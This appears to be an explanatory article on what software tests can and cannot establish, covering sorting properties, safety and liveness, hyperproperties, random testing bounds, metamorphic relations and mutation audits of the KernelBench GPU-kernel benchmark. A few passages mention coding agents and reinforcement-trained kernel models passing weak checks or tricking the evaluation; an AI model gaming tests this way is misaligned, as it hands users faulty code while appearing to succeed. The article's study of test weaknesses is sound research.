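# Which software properties tests can pin down: concurrency, floating-point arithmetic and visual interfaces

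## What does it take for tests to pin down behaviour?

SWEBOK's *Chapter 4*, the testing chapter of a reference guide to software engineering, describes software testing as checking that a program behaves as expected on a finite set of cases, chosen from a usually infinite range of possible inputs. A tester therefore always has to infer from a few runs how the program would behave in all the others. That inference is safe in practice for many programs, but much less safe for those whose parts run at the same time, those that calculate with rounded numbers, and those whose output is visual.

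Coding agents, which are language models that use tools to write, run and revise code, have made this question more pressing. They are often told to keep going until the tests pass. If nobody reads the code afterwards, the tests are the only check for faults before people use the program.

### Specifications, tests and oracles

A specification describes what a program should do, and an implementation is a program written to do it. One specification can have many correct implementations, which may use different languages and internal methods. To test an implementation, a tester needs an input and an oracle, which is any means of deciding whether the output is right. Barr, Harman and colleagues observe in their survey, *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, that generating inputs automatically has advanced a great deal, while judging outputs automatically has received far less attention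 and remains less well solved.

An example-based test fixes one input and the output expected for it: reversing the list [1, 2, 3] must give [3, 2, 1]. A property-based test is a rule for all inputs, which a tool tries on many generated ones. *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?* (2023) gives the general form as

∀x ∈ X : P(x, f(x))

where f is the function under test, X is the set of possible inputs and P is the rule that must hold between an input and its output. The tool draws random values of x, runs f on each and checks P. This cannot prove that no violation exists, but it reaches inputs that nobody thought of writing down. Hughes (2020), in *How to Specify It!*, calls this testing against a specification instead of a set of examples.

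The hard part is choosing P. A good P describes the right output without computing it. The tester has no expected output ready for a random list, and could only compute one by writing the function a second time. Hughes warns in slides on the same subject that this second version is no easier to write and is likely to contain the same mistakes.

An oracle can make two kinds of error: wrong acceptance, when a faulty program passes the check, and wrong rejection, when a correct program fails it. (Papers on testing use "false positive" for either one.) Barr and colleagues define both by comparison with the ground truth, an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer. They call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is right, and complete if it accepts everything that is right. A real oracle cannot in general be both. Wrong acceptances let faults through, while wrong rejections lead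 people to look for faults that do not exist and tempt them to loosen the check.

A test suite pins down a behaviour if every implementation that someone is likely to submit, and that passes the suite, has that behaviour. This depends on who or what writes the code, as well as on the tests. For example, a program can pass any finite list of examples by storing the expected answers, even if it returns nonsense for every other input. A programmer trying to do the job would not submit such a program, so the examples may be enough for that programmer's work. They may not be enough for a search process that keeps any program that passes.

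### Sorting a list

Sorting is an easy case, and *Choosing properties in practice, part 1*, from the tutorial site F# for Fun and Profit, works through it in detail. After each proposed rule, the tutorial introduces an imaginary malicious programmer who looks for an incorrect function that passes.

One early rule for a sorting function is that adding 1 to every element and then sorting must give the same list as sorting first and then adding 1. A function that returns the list unchanged also satisfies this rule. A better rule is to append the smallest possible integer to the list and require that it come out first. The do-nothing function fails this test, but because the test always appends the same integer, another function can pass all 100 generated tests by checking for that integer in last place, moving it to the front and leaving the rest unsorted.

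The obvious rule for testing a sorting function is that each element of the output must be no larger than the next. A function that always returns an empty list passes, because an empty list has no two elements out of order. Requiring the output to be as long as the input excludes that function, but not one that fills the output with copies of the first element, turning [1, 2, 3] into [1, 1, 1]. Both functions fail once the tester also requires the output to be a rearrangement of the input, with every element occurring as many times as before.

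If a sorting function's output must be ordered and must be a rearrangement of the input, only one output is possible for each input. *Equivalence Checking of Non-deterministic Operations* (2019) gives a short proof. Suppose two outputs satisfy both rules for the same input. If the input is empty, both outputs are empty. Otherwise, each output begins with a smallest element of the input, so their first elements are equal. Removing that element from both leaves two ordered rearrangements of the same shorter list, and repeating the step shows that the outputs agree at every position. The two rules therefore determine the expected output without the tester having to write it. *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026) uses the same rules as its whole definition of a correct sorting function, but as a theorem to prove for every list rather than a test to run on some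 lists.

The result holds only if equal elements are interchangeable, as equal integers are. If a program sorts customer records by surname, two customers called Smith can come out in either order, and the tester must add a rule if their order matters.

The rearrangement rule also has to be quick to check. F# for Fun and Profit checks it by going through one list and deleting each element from the other. Listing every rearrangement and looking for the output among them would take too long, since a list of ten different items already has 3,628,800. Sorting both lists and comparing them would rely on the function under test.

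People writing tests can easily miss a requirement. *Using Relational Problems to Teach Property-Based Testing* (2020) describes a course in which students wrote checkers for sorted output. The teachers tried the checkers on outputs that each broke just one requirement: same size, same elements or correct order. Four checkers enforced the order but accepted outputs with the wrong size and outputs with the wrong elements.

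A numerical score can hide such a gap. The tool FitSpec uses mutation analysis to score a set of properties by the share of deliberately altered versions of a function that they exclude. Its tutorial builds up a set for sorting, starting with no properties and a score of 0%. Requiring that an empty list stays empty excludes about half of the altered versions. Adding a rule that one-element lists stay unchanged raises the score to 73%, and adding a rule on length raises it to 97%. A final set scores 99% by requiring that one-element lists stay unchanged, that the length stays the same and that the output contains an element exactly when the input does.

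None of those rules requires the output to be in order. The simplest surviving fault turns [0, 1] into [1, 0], and a function that returns every list untouched would satisfy all three rules. The score is high because the altered versions shown in the tutorial are very different from such a lazy implementation: they are correct sorting functions changed to return a wrong answer for one particular list.

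Two short rules succeed here for three reasons. The test controls everything that affects the result, since the list is the only input and the same list gives the same output on every run. Equality is the right comparison, because an integer that is close to the correct one is still wrong. And the tester can write down the wanted result, either directly or through rules that only one output satisfies. When all three conditions hold, the main remaining gap is untried inputs, and testing more of them narrows it.

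### A library without code

Real software can meet these conditions too. In January 2026 the developer Drew Breunig released whenwords, a library for putting times into words, and explained it in a post titled *All You Need is Specs?*. The library contains no code, only a specification of about 500 lines, a file of tests written as input and output pairs, and a short prompt with instructions for a coding agent to write the five functions in the user's chosen language and run the tests until they all pass.

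The README of Breunig's *whenwords* (2026) describes five functions. One turns a timestamp into a phrase such as "3 hours ago". Another turns a number of seconds into a duration such as "2 hours, 30 minutes", and a third converts durations back into seconds. The other two produce contextual dates such as "Yesterday" and compact date ranges such as "March 5–7, 2024". According to its installation file, whenwords has 125 tests, with the most (36) for relative times and the fewest (9) for date ranges.

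Examples suit this job well. The function behind "3 hours ago" takes the reference time as an input, so its answer does not depend on when the test runs. The outputs are short strings that anyone can write down in advance and a test can compare exactly. Breunig adds that the functions have few dependencies, rest on a well-defined standard for time and need little computing power, so a clumsy implementation does little harm. Claude Opus 4.5, working in the coding tool Claude Code, produced a passing version on the first attempt in every language Breunig tried.

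That is good evidence that an agent can meet such a suite, but somewhat weaker evidence that the suite pins the behaviour down, because Breunig reports no comparison of the versions on inputs outside the 125. The agent also had the written specification, and it is easier to constrain an implementer with examples when it reads the rules and tries to follow them.

Breunig does not think the approach extends to software in general, and gives five reasons for still wanting libraries that come with code:

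- **Performance.** Long and careful standards exist for the languages of web pages, so one could imagine a browser shipped as a specification. But Breunig wants to open hundreds of tabs without memory leaks, and expects that to come from many users meeting strange pages and from fixes preserved in code.
- **Testing.** A line added to the specification to cure a fault in the Elixir version may upset the Ruby or Python version. The maintainer might have to rebuild and test the library with four coding agents in twenty languages. The amount to test grows quickly too: against the 125 tests of whenwords, Breunig sets the 51,445 of the database SQLite.
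- **Support.** If every customer has a separately generated program, the supplier can hardly reproduce a customer's bug, and longer specifications make it likelier that the programs differ significantly.
- **Updates.** Foundational software such as the web server nginx or the database Postgres needs continual security fixes.
- **Community.** Many users find more bugs, and many contributors fix more of them.

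Updates and community concern upkeep, and would matter even if the tests were perfect. The points about performance and support are more directly relevant to whether tests pin down behaviour. Input and output pairs do not constrain speed or memory use. When two generated programs pass the same suite but behave differently for two customers, the suite has not pinned down the behaviour that differs.

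### Where the conditions fail

More examples would help with a larger library of the same kind. They help much less where one of the three conditions is missing.

A tester does not control all of the input to a concurrent program. Such a program runs several threads, each a sequence of steps, at the same time, and the machine and its operating system determine the schedule, which is the order in which the steps interleave. Suppose two threads call the same function with the same arguments in every run, each adding a deposit to a balance of 100. The total is right if one thread finishes before the other starts, but one deposit is lost if both read the balance before either writes back its result. Barr and colleagues count as a stimulus anything that can change a system's observable behaviour, including factors in the environment that the tester never passed in, so the schedule is a stimulus.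 According to SWEBOK, an input value is not always enough to specify a test, because a nondeterministic system may react differently to the same input.

Floating-point results are hard to compare because computers store most fractions rounded to a fixed number of binary digits and round again after nearly every operation. Adding the same numbers in a different order can therefore give a slightly different sum. Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring the Checker* that two correct programs can disagree for this reason alone. A test for exact equality would reject some correct programs, so testers allow a tolerance, a permitted difference from a reference result, which risks accepting incorrect programs.

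Nobody has written down in full what people want from a visual interface. A specification can fix a colour or a width in pixels, but it is far harder to list in advance everything that would make a page look crowded or a label seem to belong to the wrong button. According to Barr and colleagues, when no specification or automatic oracle is adequate, a person judges the result using informal expectations and norms, and that person's time becomes the main cost of testing.

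### KernelBench

GPU kernels fail more than one of these conditions. A GPU kernel is a small program that thousands of threads run at once on a graphics processor. Kernels carry out the arithmetic of modern machine learning, mostly in floating point, so both the schedule and the rounding can affect what they return. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, rank writing fast kernels among the most demanding tasks in system software. Researchers have also measured the quality of the tests for this task, largely through one benchmark.

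*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents 250 tasks for language models. One hundred involve a single operation, such as a matrix multiplication, another hundred involve a short chain of operations, and fifty involve a whole neural network. In each task, the model receives working code written with PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and must return a replacement that computes the same thing faster.

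The benchmark contains no expected outputs and uses the PyTorch code as the reference. A generator fills input arrays of a fixed shape with random numbers. The reference and the new kernel both process them, and the check compares the two outputs element by element, accepting differences within a tolerance. A kernel that passes five such trials counts as correct, and the benchmark then times it against the reference. Du and colleagues give the official absolute and relative tolerances as 10⁻² each. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) distinguishes this setting, which dates from the original paper, from a later hardened variant that allows only 10⁻⁴ for 32-bit numbers.

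Ouyang and colleagues chose random trials because no general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent. To choose the number of trials, they tested 100 generated kernels with five random inputs and with 100. Fifty kernels passed every trial in both conditions. Nineteen returned wrong values on every trial, and the other 31 returned outputs of the wrong shape, crashed or failed to compile. No kernel passed some trials and failed others. This supports using five inputs rather than 100 from the same source. A different source might have exposed other faults, because a kernel that fails only on unusual numbers could pass 100 ordinary trials as easily as five.

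Accounts differ on how the test inputs are drawn. The sample task that Ouyang and colleagues print uses normally distributed numbers centred on zero, and Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update from the benchmark's makers, gives the same distribution as the default. Zhang and colleagues say the standard tests draw evenly from the range between 0 and 1, which contains no negative numbers. The update also lets users choose wider distributions, and it repairs tasks that were poor tests of correctness. Some had outputs no bigger than the tolerance, and others reduced algebraically to a constant, whatever the input.

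KernelBench began as a way to compare models, but developers also train models on it. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, used 180 of its tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model produces attempts and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of attempt more frequent. They scored each kernel as

S = 0.3 · correct + (reference time ÷ kernel time) · correct

where "correct" is 1 if the kernel passes the check and 0 if it does not. A passing kernel that matches the speed of the reference earns 1.3, one that runs twice as fast earns 2.3, and a failing kernel earns nothing. Several other groups have trained kernel-writing models by reinforcement learning, among them the makers of CUDA Agent and AutoTriton, two systems in the survey *Towards Automated Kernel Generation in the Era of LLMs* (2026).

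Baronio and colleagues added separate rules to catch kernels that copied the reference or tricked the evaluation. If a faulty kernel gets past those rules, its score depends entirely on the numerical check. A faulty kernel that passes this check scores as much as a correct one of the same speed, and more if skipping part of the computation made it faster.

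## Which properties can test runs refute?

KernelBench rejects a kernel if it produces a single wrong result. To refute some other rules, a tester has to compare two runs, and there are rules that no finite number of runs can refute, however faulty the program is.

### Safety and liveness

In *Defining Liveness* (1985), Alpern and Schneider treat one execution of a program as an infinite sequence of states. If the program stops, its last state repeats forever. A property is a set of executions, and a program has the property if all its executions are in the set. A tester sees only a finite beginning of an execution, so a test run can refute a property only if that beginning is enough to show that the execution is outside the set.

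A safety property states that some bad thing never happens. Formally, P is a safety property if every execution outside P has a finite beginning α such that

αβ ∉ P for every continuation β

The bad thing has happened by the end of α, and nothing later can undo it. For example, "the balance never goes negative" is a safety property. If a balance goes from 100 to 40 and then to −10, those three states refute the property, even if a deposit follows.

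A liveness property states that some good thing eventually happens. Formally, P is a liveness property if for every finite run α

αβ ∈ P for at least one continuation β

"Every request is eventually answered" is a liveness property. A tester who sends a request and gets no answer for an hour, or even a year, has not refuted it, because the answer could still come later.

In practice, testers set a deadline. "Every request gets an answer within 30 seconds" is a safety property, and one run in which a request goes unanswered for 30 seconds refutes it. This rule is stricter than requiring an answer eventually, so a slow program can break it while still answering every request. Testers can also use knowledge of the program's internals. If a deterministic program receives no further input and returns to exactly the same state as before, it will repeat the same steps forever.

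Alpern and Schneider prove that every property P is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Let S be the smallest safety property that contains P, and let L contain every execution except those in S but not in P. The executions in both S and L are then exactly those in P. L is a liveness property because, if some finite run had no continuation in L, all its continuations would be in S but outside P. Removing them from S would leave a smaller safety property that still contained P, contradicting the choice of S.

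For a sorting function, the safety part is that it never returns a wrong list, and the liveness part is that it eventually returns a list. A function that runs forever satisfies the safety part, which is one reason test runners have time limits.

### Rules about several runs

The rule "the same input always gives the same output" applies to a program's runs taken together, not to each run separately. A run in which the input 3 gives 7 is acceptable by itself, and so is a run in which it gives 8, but a program that can do both breaks the rule. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) represent a program by the set of all its runs and define a hyperproperty as a set of such sets. The hyperproperty for a rule contains the sets that represent the programs the rule allows.

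Clarkson and Schneider call a rule k-safety if, whenever a program breaks it, at most k finite runs are enough to refute it, and no longer or additional runs could reverse the verdict. An ordinary safety property has k = 1, and "the same input always gives the same output" has k = 2. For example, if two threads each deposit 10 in an account holding 100, and one run ends with 120 and another with 110, the two runs together refute the second rule. They also describe a system that splits a secret into k shares and outputs one share per run. Refuting the rule that it must never reveal all k shares may take k runs.

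A tester can check such a rule with familiar tools. Clarkson and Schneider prove that a k-safety rule for one program is equivalent to an ordinary safety property of k copies running side by side. For k = 2, a test can call the function twice and compare the results. Finding runs that conflict is harder. *Quickstrom* (2022), which describes a property-based testing tool for web applications, notes that a counterexample to such a rule is a group of runs instead of a single run, and predicts that random exploration of large applications will find few counterexamples.

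Refuting "secrets do not affect public output" also takes two runs if the program is deterministic. Suppose a staff directory stores salaries but should reveal only names. The tester runs it once with Alice's salary at 40,000 and once at 60,000, changing nothing else. If the names come out in a different order, the salary has affected the public output. *Hypertesting of Programs* (Pasqua, Ceccato and Tonella, 2024) presents two tools that generate such groups of runs automatically. They outperformed Phosphor, a tool that tracks secret data through a running program, and are designed so that they cannot raise false alarms.

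The rule becomes much harder to test if the program makes random choices. Clarkson and Schneider describe a program that unpredictably chooses whether to output 0, 1 or a secret bit. It satisfies the policy that the possible outputs must not depend on the secret, because it can output either 0 or 1 whatever the secret is. A second program always outputs the secret bit, which violates the policy. Every run of the second program is also a possible run of the first, so no finite record of runs can logically prove that the policy has failed.

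Statistics may still help. If the harmless program makes each choice a third of the time, it outputs 0 in two thirds of runs when the secret is 0. The chance of 100 zeros in a row is then less than one in 10¹⁷. But this argument requires assuming how often the program makes each choice, which the policy does not specify.

The rule is hard to refute because it requires every run to have another run that matches it in some way, and a missing match might turn up in the next run. *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties* (Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues, 2019) proves that for a broad class of such rules, no finite set of observations can show whether the rule holds or is broken, unless the observer also knows something about which runs the program can produce.

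Some properties are exceptions because the matching run need not come from the program. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa, 2025) gives the example of linearizability, a rule for concurrent data structures. A checker for linearizability can construct all the candidate matches by reordering a finite list of operations.

Test runs may also be unable to refute a claim about an average. Clarkson and Schneider consider the rule that the mean response time over all executions is at most one second. Even if every run observed so far is slow, enough fast runs could still bring the mean within the limit. A limit on the response time of each execution, by contrast, would be an ordinary safety property.

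### A stored table passes any finite suite

Even for a safety property that one run can refute, the tester may never try the right input. Suppose a suite has inputs x₁, …, xₙ, and a correct deterministic program f passes it. Let g be a program that stores the pairs

(x₁, f(x₁)), …, (xₙ, f(xₙ))

and returns the stored output for each of these inputs, and 0 for any other input. On every input in the suite, g gives the same output as f, so it passes too. It is wrong on every other input for which 0 is not the right answer.

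The argument holds for any n, so adding tests only makes the table longer. Rules about several runs do not help if the table contains all the inputs used in those runs. The exception is a suite that covers every possible input. For example, a function of a single byte has only 256 possible inputs, and a table with the right answer for each is a correct program.

Testing is still useful if the programmer is trying to write a correct program and comes close, an assumption called the competent programmer hypothesis. Any remaining faults are then mistakes rather than attempts to get around the tests.

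Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, call a group of inputs homogeneous if the program succeeds on all of them or fails on all of them. One test is then enough to show whether the program works for the whole group, including inputs that nobody tried. One of their examples is a program that classifies triangles by the lengths of their sides. If its code handles all equilateral triangles in the same way, a test with sides 5, 5 and 5 also covers 6, 6 and 6. This assumption fails if the program looks up its answers in a stored table that contains only the first triangle.

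It is hard to know that a group is homogeneous. Hamlet and Taylor consider groups in which all inputs have the same expected output and the same actual output. These groups are perfectly homogeneous, but the tester would have to show that no group exists in which the expected and actual outputs differ. Showing this would already prove the program correct and make the tests unnecessary.

### What random inputs add

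Nobody can store the answers to a small set of tests in advance without knowing the inputs, so fresh random inputs make the table trick much harder. They also allow a numerical statement about untried inputs. Suppose a tester draws inputs independently from one distribution, and the program fails on each with probability p. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, give the probability of N passes in a row as

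(1 − p)ᴺ

Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

since −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. If the failure probability were higher than this, fewer than 5% of such test sessions would end without a failure. After N passes, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below about 3/N. A hundred passes give a bound of about 3%, and it takes about 3,000 to get down to one in a thousand.

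The approximation is poor for very small N. For KernelBench's five trials, the exact formula gives 45%, so on this calculation alone a kernel that fails on four inputs in ten could still pass. The justification for using five trials is instead the benchmark's own comparison with 100 random inputs.

Littlewood and Wright's example is the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The requirement was at most one failure per thousand demands, with 99% confidence. Under their model, the software must handle 4,602 demands without a failure to meet it, one fewer than in the classical calculation. If the software fails during the test and the developers repair it, repeating the same test is too lenient, because even a program that nobody repairs will pass eventually if it gets enough attempts. Under their model, if the failure came on the 1,000th demand, the repaired version must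 handle 5,635 further demands without failing.

A coding agent that revises its program until a random test passes may get that pass by chance. A program whose failure probability is exactly at the 95% bound has a 5% chance of passing one session. Over 20 independent sessions, its chance of passing at least once is 64%, even if no revision improves it. The 3/N bound applies to a test planned in advance, and overstates the evidence if someone reports only the last of many attempts.

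The bound also doesn't apply to inputs from a different distribution. If a test draws numbers evenly between 0 and 1, a kernel that mishandles every negative number can pass a million times. If a function of a 32-bit integer fails only on zero, a test that draws all the integers equally often will hit zero about once in 4.3 billion draws, but users may enter zero every day. One set of tests often won't be good at both building confidence in daily performance and finding failures. According to Hamlet and Taylor, the first goal requires inputs that resemble typical use, while the second calls for peculiar ones.

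Independence between tests is a further assumption. Littlewood and Wright find it reasonable for a reactor because emergencies are far apart in time, but tests of a program that keeps data between calls can influence one another. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) derive conservative bounds that account for doubts about independence.

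### When nobody knows the right answer

The reactor calculation also assumed that someone could decide correctly whether the software had handled each demand. For many programs nobody can, sometimes because the program was written to compute answers that nobody knows. The difficulty of judging outputs is known as the oracle problem, where an oracle is a means of deciding whether an output is correct. Elaine Weyuker called a program non-testable if it has no oracle, or if using the oracle would take too much effort in practice.

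Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, offer a way to find faults without an oracle. One example is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. A tester can easily check that the path exists, but in a large network will find it hard to check that no path is shorter. If every link works in both directions, the shortest distance from A to C must equal the shortest distance from C to A, so the tester runs the program both ways and compares the answers.

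Consider a program that finds the shortest journey time between two points in a network where every link takes the same time in both directions. It should keep the smaller of the old and new times to each point, but it always overwrites the old one. Suppose the direct journey between A and B takes 1 minute, between A and C takes 2, and between B and C takes 5. Asked for the time from A to C, the program first finds the direct route of 2 minutes, then visits B and replaces this with 1 + 5 = 6. Asked for the time from C to A, it reaches A directly and returns 2. The two answers should be equal, so the tester can see that the program is faulty without knowing which answer is right.

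A rule like this is a metamorphic relation. A later review by Chen, Kuo and colleagues, also titled *Metamorphic Testing*, defines them as necessary properties of a function that relate several inputs and their expected outputs. For a deterministic program, refuting a relation between two inputs takes two runs, as with a 2-safety rule. Testers can write such relations for arithmetic and page layouts too.

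A correct program must satisfy a metamorphic relation, but a wrong program can satisfy it too. A path program that returned 0 for every pair of points would give the same distance in both directions. Chen, Cheung and Yiu also suggest splitting a path at a point and checking that the distances of the two parts add up to the whole, but this program would pass that check too. The add-1 rule for sorting is another metamorphic relation, and a do-nothing function satisfies it. Metamorphic relations can reduce the need for an oracle, but a tester has to choose them with likely faults in mind.

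### Property types compared

The table below sorts rules by how many runs could refute them in principle. Finding those runs and recognising the fault are separate problems. For example, one run can show a negative balance, but only if the threads happen to follow a bad schedule. A crowded page can appear in a single screenshot, but whoever checks it needs a way to judge crowding.

| Type of rule | What can refute it | Concurrency | Floating-point arithmetic | Visual interface |
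|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | One run | The balance never goes negative | Finite inputs never produce an undefined result | No label extends beyond its button |
| 2-safety | Two runs | The same input always gives the same output | The same numbers always give exactly the same sum | The same page and window size always give the same image |
| Liveness | No finite number of runs | Every request is eventually answered | The calculation eventually settles on a value | The loading symbol eventually disappears |
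| Every run must have a matching run | No finite number of runs, without further knowledge of the program | Every output possible with one secret is possible with any other | With random rounding, any result that one run rounds up, another rounds down | Any randomly chosen banner that one visitor sees, another visitor can see |

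## Which kinds of fault do test suites miss?

Researchers measure how often a test suite misses faults by deliberately adding faults to a correct program and counting how many the tests detect. FitSpec's percentages for sorting rules come from this method, called mutation analysis.

### How mutation analysis works

Take a function that returns the larger of two numbers. If a > b it returns a, and otherwise it returns b.

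1. **Insert faults.** A tool applies fixed rules to the source code, making one small change at a time. Suppose it produces three altered versions. Version A replaces > with ≥, version B replaces > with <, and version C returns b in both cases.
2. **Discard equivalent programs.** Version A always gives the same answer as the original, because the change matters only when a and b are equal. No test could detect it, so it should not count against the suite.
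3. **Require an input that exposes the fault.** For the inputs 5 and 2, versions B and C both return 2, so both faults are detectable.
4. **Score the suite.** Suppose the only test requires the inputs 2 and 5 to give 5. Version B returns 2 and fails, while version C returns 5 and passes. The suite has detected one of two detectable faults and scores 50%.

No general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent, so the second step catches only the obvious cases. The third step removes the rest, but also removes real faults that nobody has found a way to expose.

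### Faults in GPU kernels

Du and colleagues used this method to measure KernelBench's official check. The benchmark's PyTorch references rely on closed libraries, so there was no source code to alter. The researchers instead had a language model write a separate kernel for each problem, and used an automatic comparison with the reference to decide which kernels to admit.

Applying 124 fault-insertion rules to kernels for 188 problems (two tables in the paper list 189) produced 10,303 altered kernels. Of these, 1,594 did not compile, and 456 were duplicates or equivalent to the original. At least one input exposed the fault in 7,384 of the remaining 8,253. An input counted only if the correct kernel passed on it, because rounding differences can push even a correct kernel outside the tolerance.

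The official check, with its five random inputs, detected 6,136 of these faults and missed 1,248, or 16.9%. The misses varied greatly by type of fault:

| Family | Example of a fault | Faults | Missed | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Adding instead of subtracting | 3,349 | 291 | 8.7% |
| Indexing | Swapping rows and columns | 749 | 108 | 14.4% |
| Semantic | Choosing the last of two equal maxima instead of the first | 858 | 128 | 14.9% |
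| Boundary | Leaving out the last few elements | 1,735 | 397 | 22.9% |
| Synchronisation | Not waiting for other threads | 400 | 111 | 27.8% |
| Precision | Storing results in 16 bits instead of 32 | 271 | 213 | 78.6% |

The numbers missed, calculated from the published percentages, add up to 1,248. The family sizes add up to 7,362, which is 22 short of the stated total, but the difference barely affects the overall rate.

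Arithmetic faults are easy to catch because random numbers exercise almost every addition and multiplication in a kernel. But they are so numerous that they still account for 291 misses, more than precision faults do.

Boundary faults often depend on the size of the input. A graphics processor divides work among blocks of threads. If each block handles 256 elements, an array of 1,000 elements needs four blocks. A faulty kernel that rounds the number of blocks down starts only three and leaves 232 elements unprocessed. With 1,024 elements, the correct and faulty kernels both start four blocks and give the same result. KernelBench's fixed input sizes tend to divide evenly, so its tests can miss this fault.

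Whether a synchronisation fault shows up depends on timing. Threads that share partial results wait at a barrier until all of them have written their values. Without the barrier, a thread may read a value too early, but Du and colleagues found that this rarely happens on small, evenly divided workloads. The check missed 58 of the 198 faults created by deleting a barrier.

Precision faults go undetected mainly because the errors they cause are smaller than the tolerance. The 78.6% miss rate also depends heavily on one rule, which stores results in 16 bits. That rule produced 183 of the 271 precision faults. The check missed 169 of those and 44 of the other 88.

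The share of faults that the check missed also varied by problem. It was about 10% for the median problem but 40–73% for the worst group, which consisted mainly of transposed convolutions and reductions (computations that combine many numbers into one).

In 48 whole neural networks, the check missed 17.3% of the faults known to be detectable. It missed the most in long chains of similar layers. In the image-recognition network VGG-19, 90% of distinct altered versions passed, though some of the alterations may have been harmless. In ResNet-18, which repeatedly rescales its intermediate values, only 11% passed.

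### Choosing inputs instead of drawing more

Ouyang and colleagues found no more faulty kernels with 100 random inputs than with five. According to Du and colleagues, the official inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, so drawing more of them cannot reveal a fault that affects only negative numbers. One such fault is leaving out ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged.

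Tests that use only inputs below 1 also miss an overflow fault in softmax, which turns a list of numbers into proportions. Softmax computes the exponential of each number, so a careful kernel first subtracts the largest number from all of them to keep the exponentials small. Without this step, an input of 100 would produce a value too large for a 32-bit number, while an input below 1 produces at most about 2.7. Drawing new values keeps the array the same size, so it also cannot expose a boundary fault that needs an uneven size.

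To find better inputs, Du and colleagues recorded which faults each of many candidate inputs detected. For each problem, they chose the input that detected the most faults, then repeatedly added the one that detected the most remaining faults. Two inputs per problem chosen this way detected 98.0% of the faults and five detected all of them, compared with 83.1% for the five official inputs.

These scores are inflated because the researchers used the same faults to choose the inputs and to score them. In a fairer test, they chose inputs using half of each problem's faults and scored them on the other half. Two inputs then detected 94.8% of the held-out faults, and five detected 96.6%. The held-out faults still came from the same 124 rules, so the test shows only that the inputs work on new examples of known kinds of fault.

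The best pair was usually one ordinary random input and one designed to expose a particular weakness. Ordinary inputs are useful because 90 of the faults showed up only on dense random numbers. If most of an array is zero, a kernel that reads the wrong element will often read another zero and still give the right answer.

Knowing the families of fault also helps in designing inputs. Du and colleagues took 1,154 faults that the official inputs had missed and tried several ways of generating new ones:

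- Random inputs over a very wide range of magnitudes detected 21.6%, and also made correct kernels fail.
- A language model that knew only that the tests might miss subtle bugs detected 42.9%.
- A model that knew the fault families and the safe range of magnitudes detected 61.0%, although it had more attempts.
- A model that saw examples of the altered code detected 57.3%.

The hardened benchmark KernelBench-Verified adds inputs multiplied by constants such as 3 and −1. These inputs raised the detection rate by 4.0 percentage points in the same researchers' audit. They cannot expose faults that appear only at other array sizes, because multiplying the values does not change the size of the array.

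### What the miss rate leaves out

The 16.9% excludes 869 altered kernels that no tested input exposed. If all of them were really faulty, the miss rate would be 25.7%.

This exclusion probably leads to an undercount of missed synchronisation faults in particular. Exposing such a fault may take a particular thread schedule as well as the right input, and all the experiments ran on one type of graphics processor. All 5 arithmetic rules produced at least one fault that some input exposed, but only 6 of the 14 synchronisation rules did. Some of the other 8 synchronisation rules, according to their descriptions, produce faults that would show only if groups of threads fell out of step.

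The faults are also artificial. Each is a single small change to a fairly plain kernel, whereas the fastest kernels use specialised hardware and more complicated structures that the rules do not cover. To check whether the faults were realistic, Du and colleagues had a language model write optimised kernels for 60 problems. Of the three that were wrong, one did not compile and the other two had faults that fit the existing families. Two examples are too few to show whether the proportions are realistic.

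### Wrong programs among those accepted

The share of accepted programs that are wrong depends on how many submissions were faulty, as well as on the test suite's miss rate. Suppose a suite accepts every correct program and misses 10% of the faulty ones. If 500 of 1,000 submissions are faulty, it accepts 50 of them along with 500 correct ones, so about 9% of accepted programs are wrong. If only 100 are faulty, the figure is about 1%. An error rate found by auditing accepted programs therefore reflects how often the programmers made mistakes as well as how many the tests missed.

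In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) audited kernels that an earlier project had generated for KernelBench. They sampled three kernels for each single-operation task and asked the language model o3-mini to find flaws and write tests for them. After checking the tests by hand, they ran them on all the project's kernels. They concluded that KernelBench had overestimated the share of correct kernels by 31 percentage points.

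One weakness was a task that computes ReLU of x − 2 for inputs between 0 and 1. The answer is always zero, so a kernel that ignores its input and returns zeros passes. But the extra tests also covered array shapes and memory layouts that KernelBench never varies. A kernel that fails only on other shapes is a poor general replacement for the PyTorch code, but it may still do everything the benchmark asks. The 31 points therefore partly reflect a stricter definition of correctness.

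Ordinary programs can also pass official tests and still be wrong. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,375 accepted C++ programs for 106 problems from AtCoder, a programming contest site. A coding agent was given each problem and one accepted solution, but not the official tests or the programs under audit. It wrote up to 50 new inputs per problem, and the expected outputs came from a vote among eight accepted solutions.

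At first, 729 programs consistently failed on the agent's inputs. The researchers withdrew 125 of these after a larger group of accepted solutions disagreed with the original eight, and another 15 because the differences were only floating-point rounding. The remaining 589 wrong programs were 2.9% of the sample. Pooling results from five agents raised the total to at least 906, or 4.4%. Both figures are lower bounds for this sample. They don't give a rate for the whole site, because the sample covers only the first 200 accepted programs per problem.

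The 589 faults included unhandled special cases, off-by-one errors and integers too large for their type. One accepted program, which looks for repeated strings, returns 0 instead of 1 for the input "aa". These problems have one exact answer for each input, so the tests mainly lacked inputs that would expose the faults.

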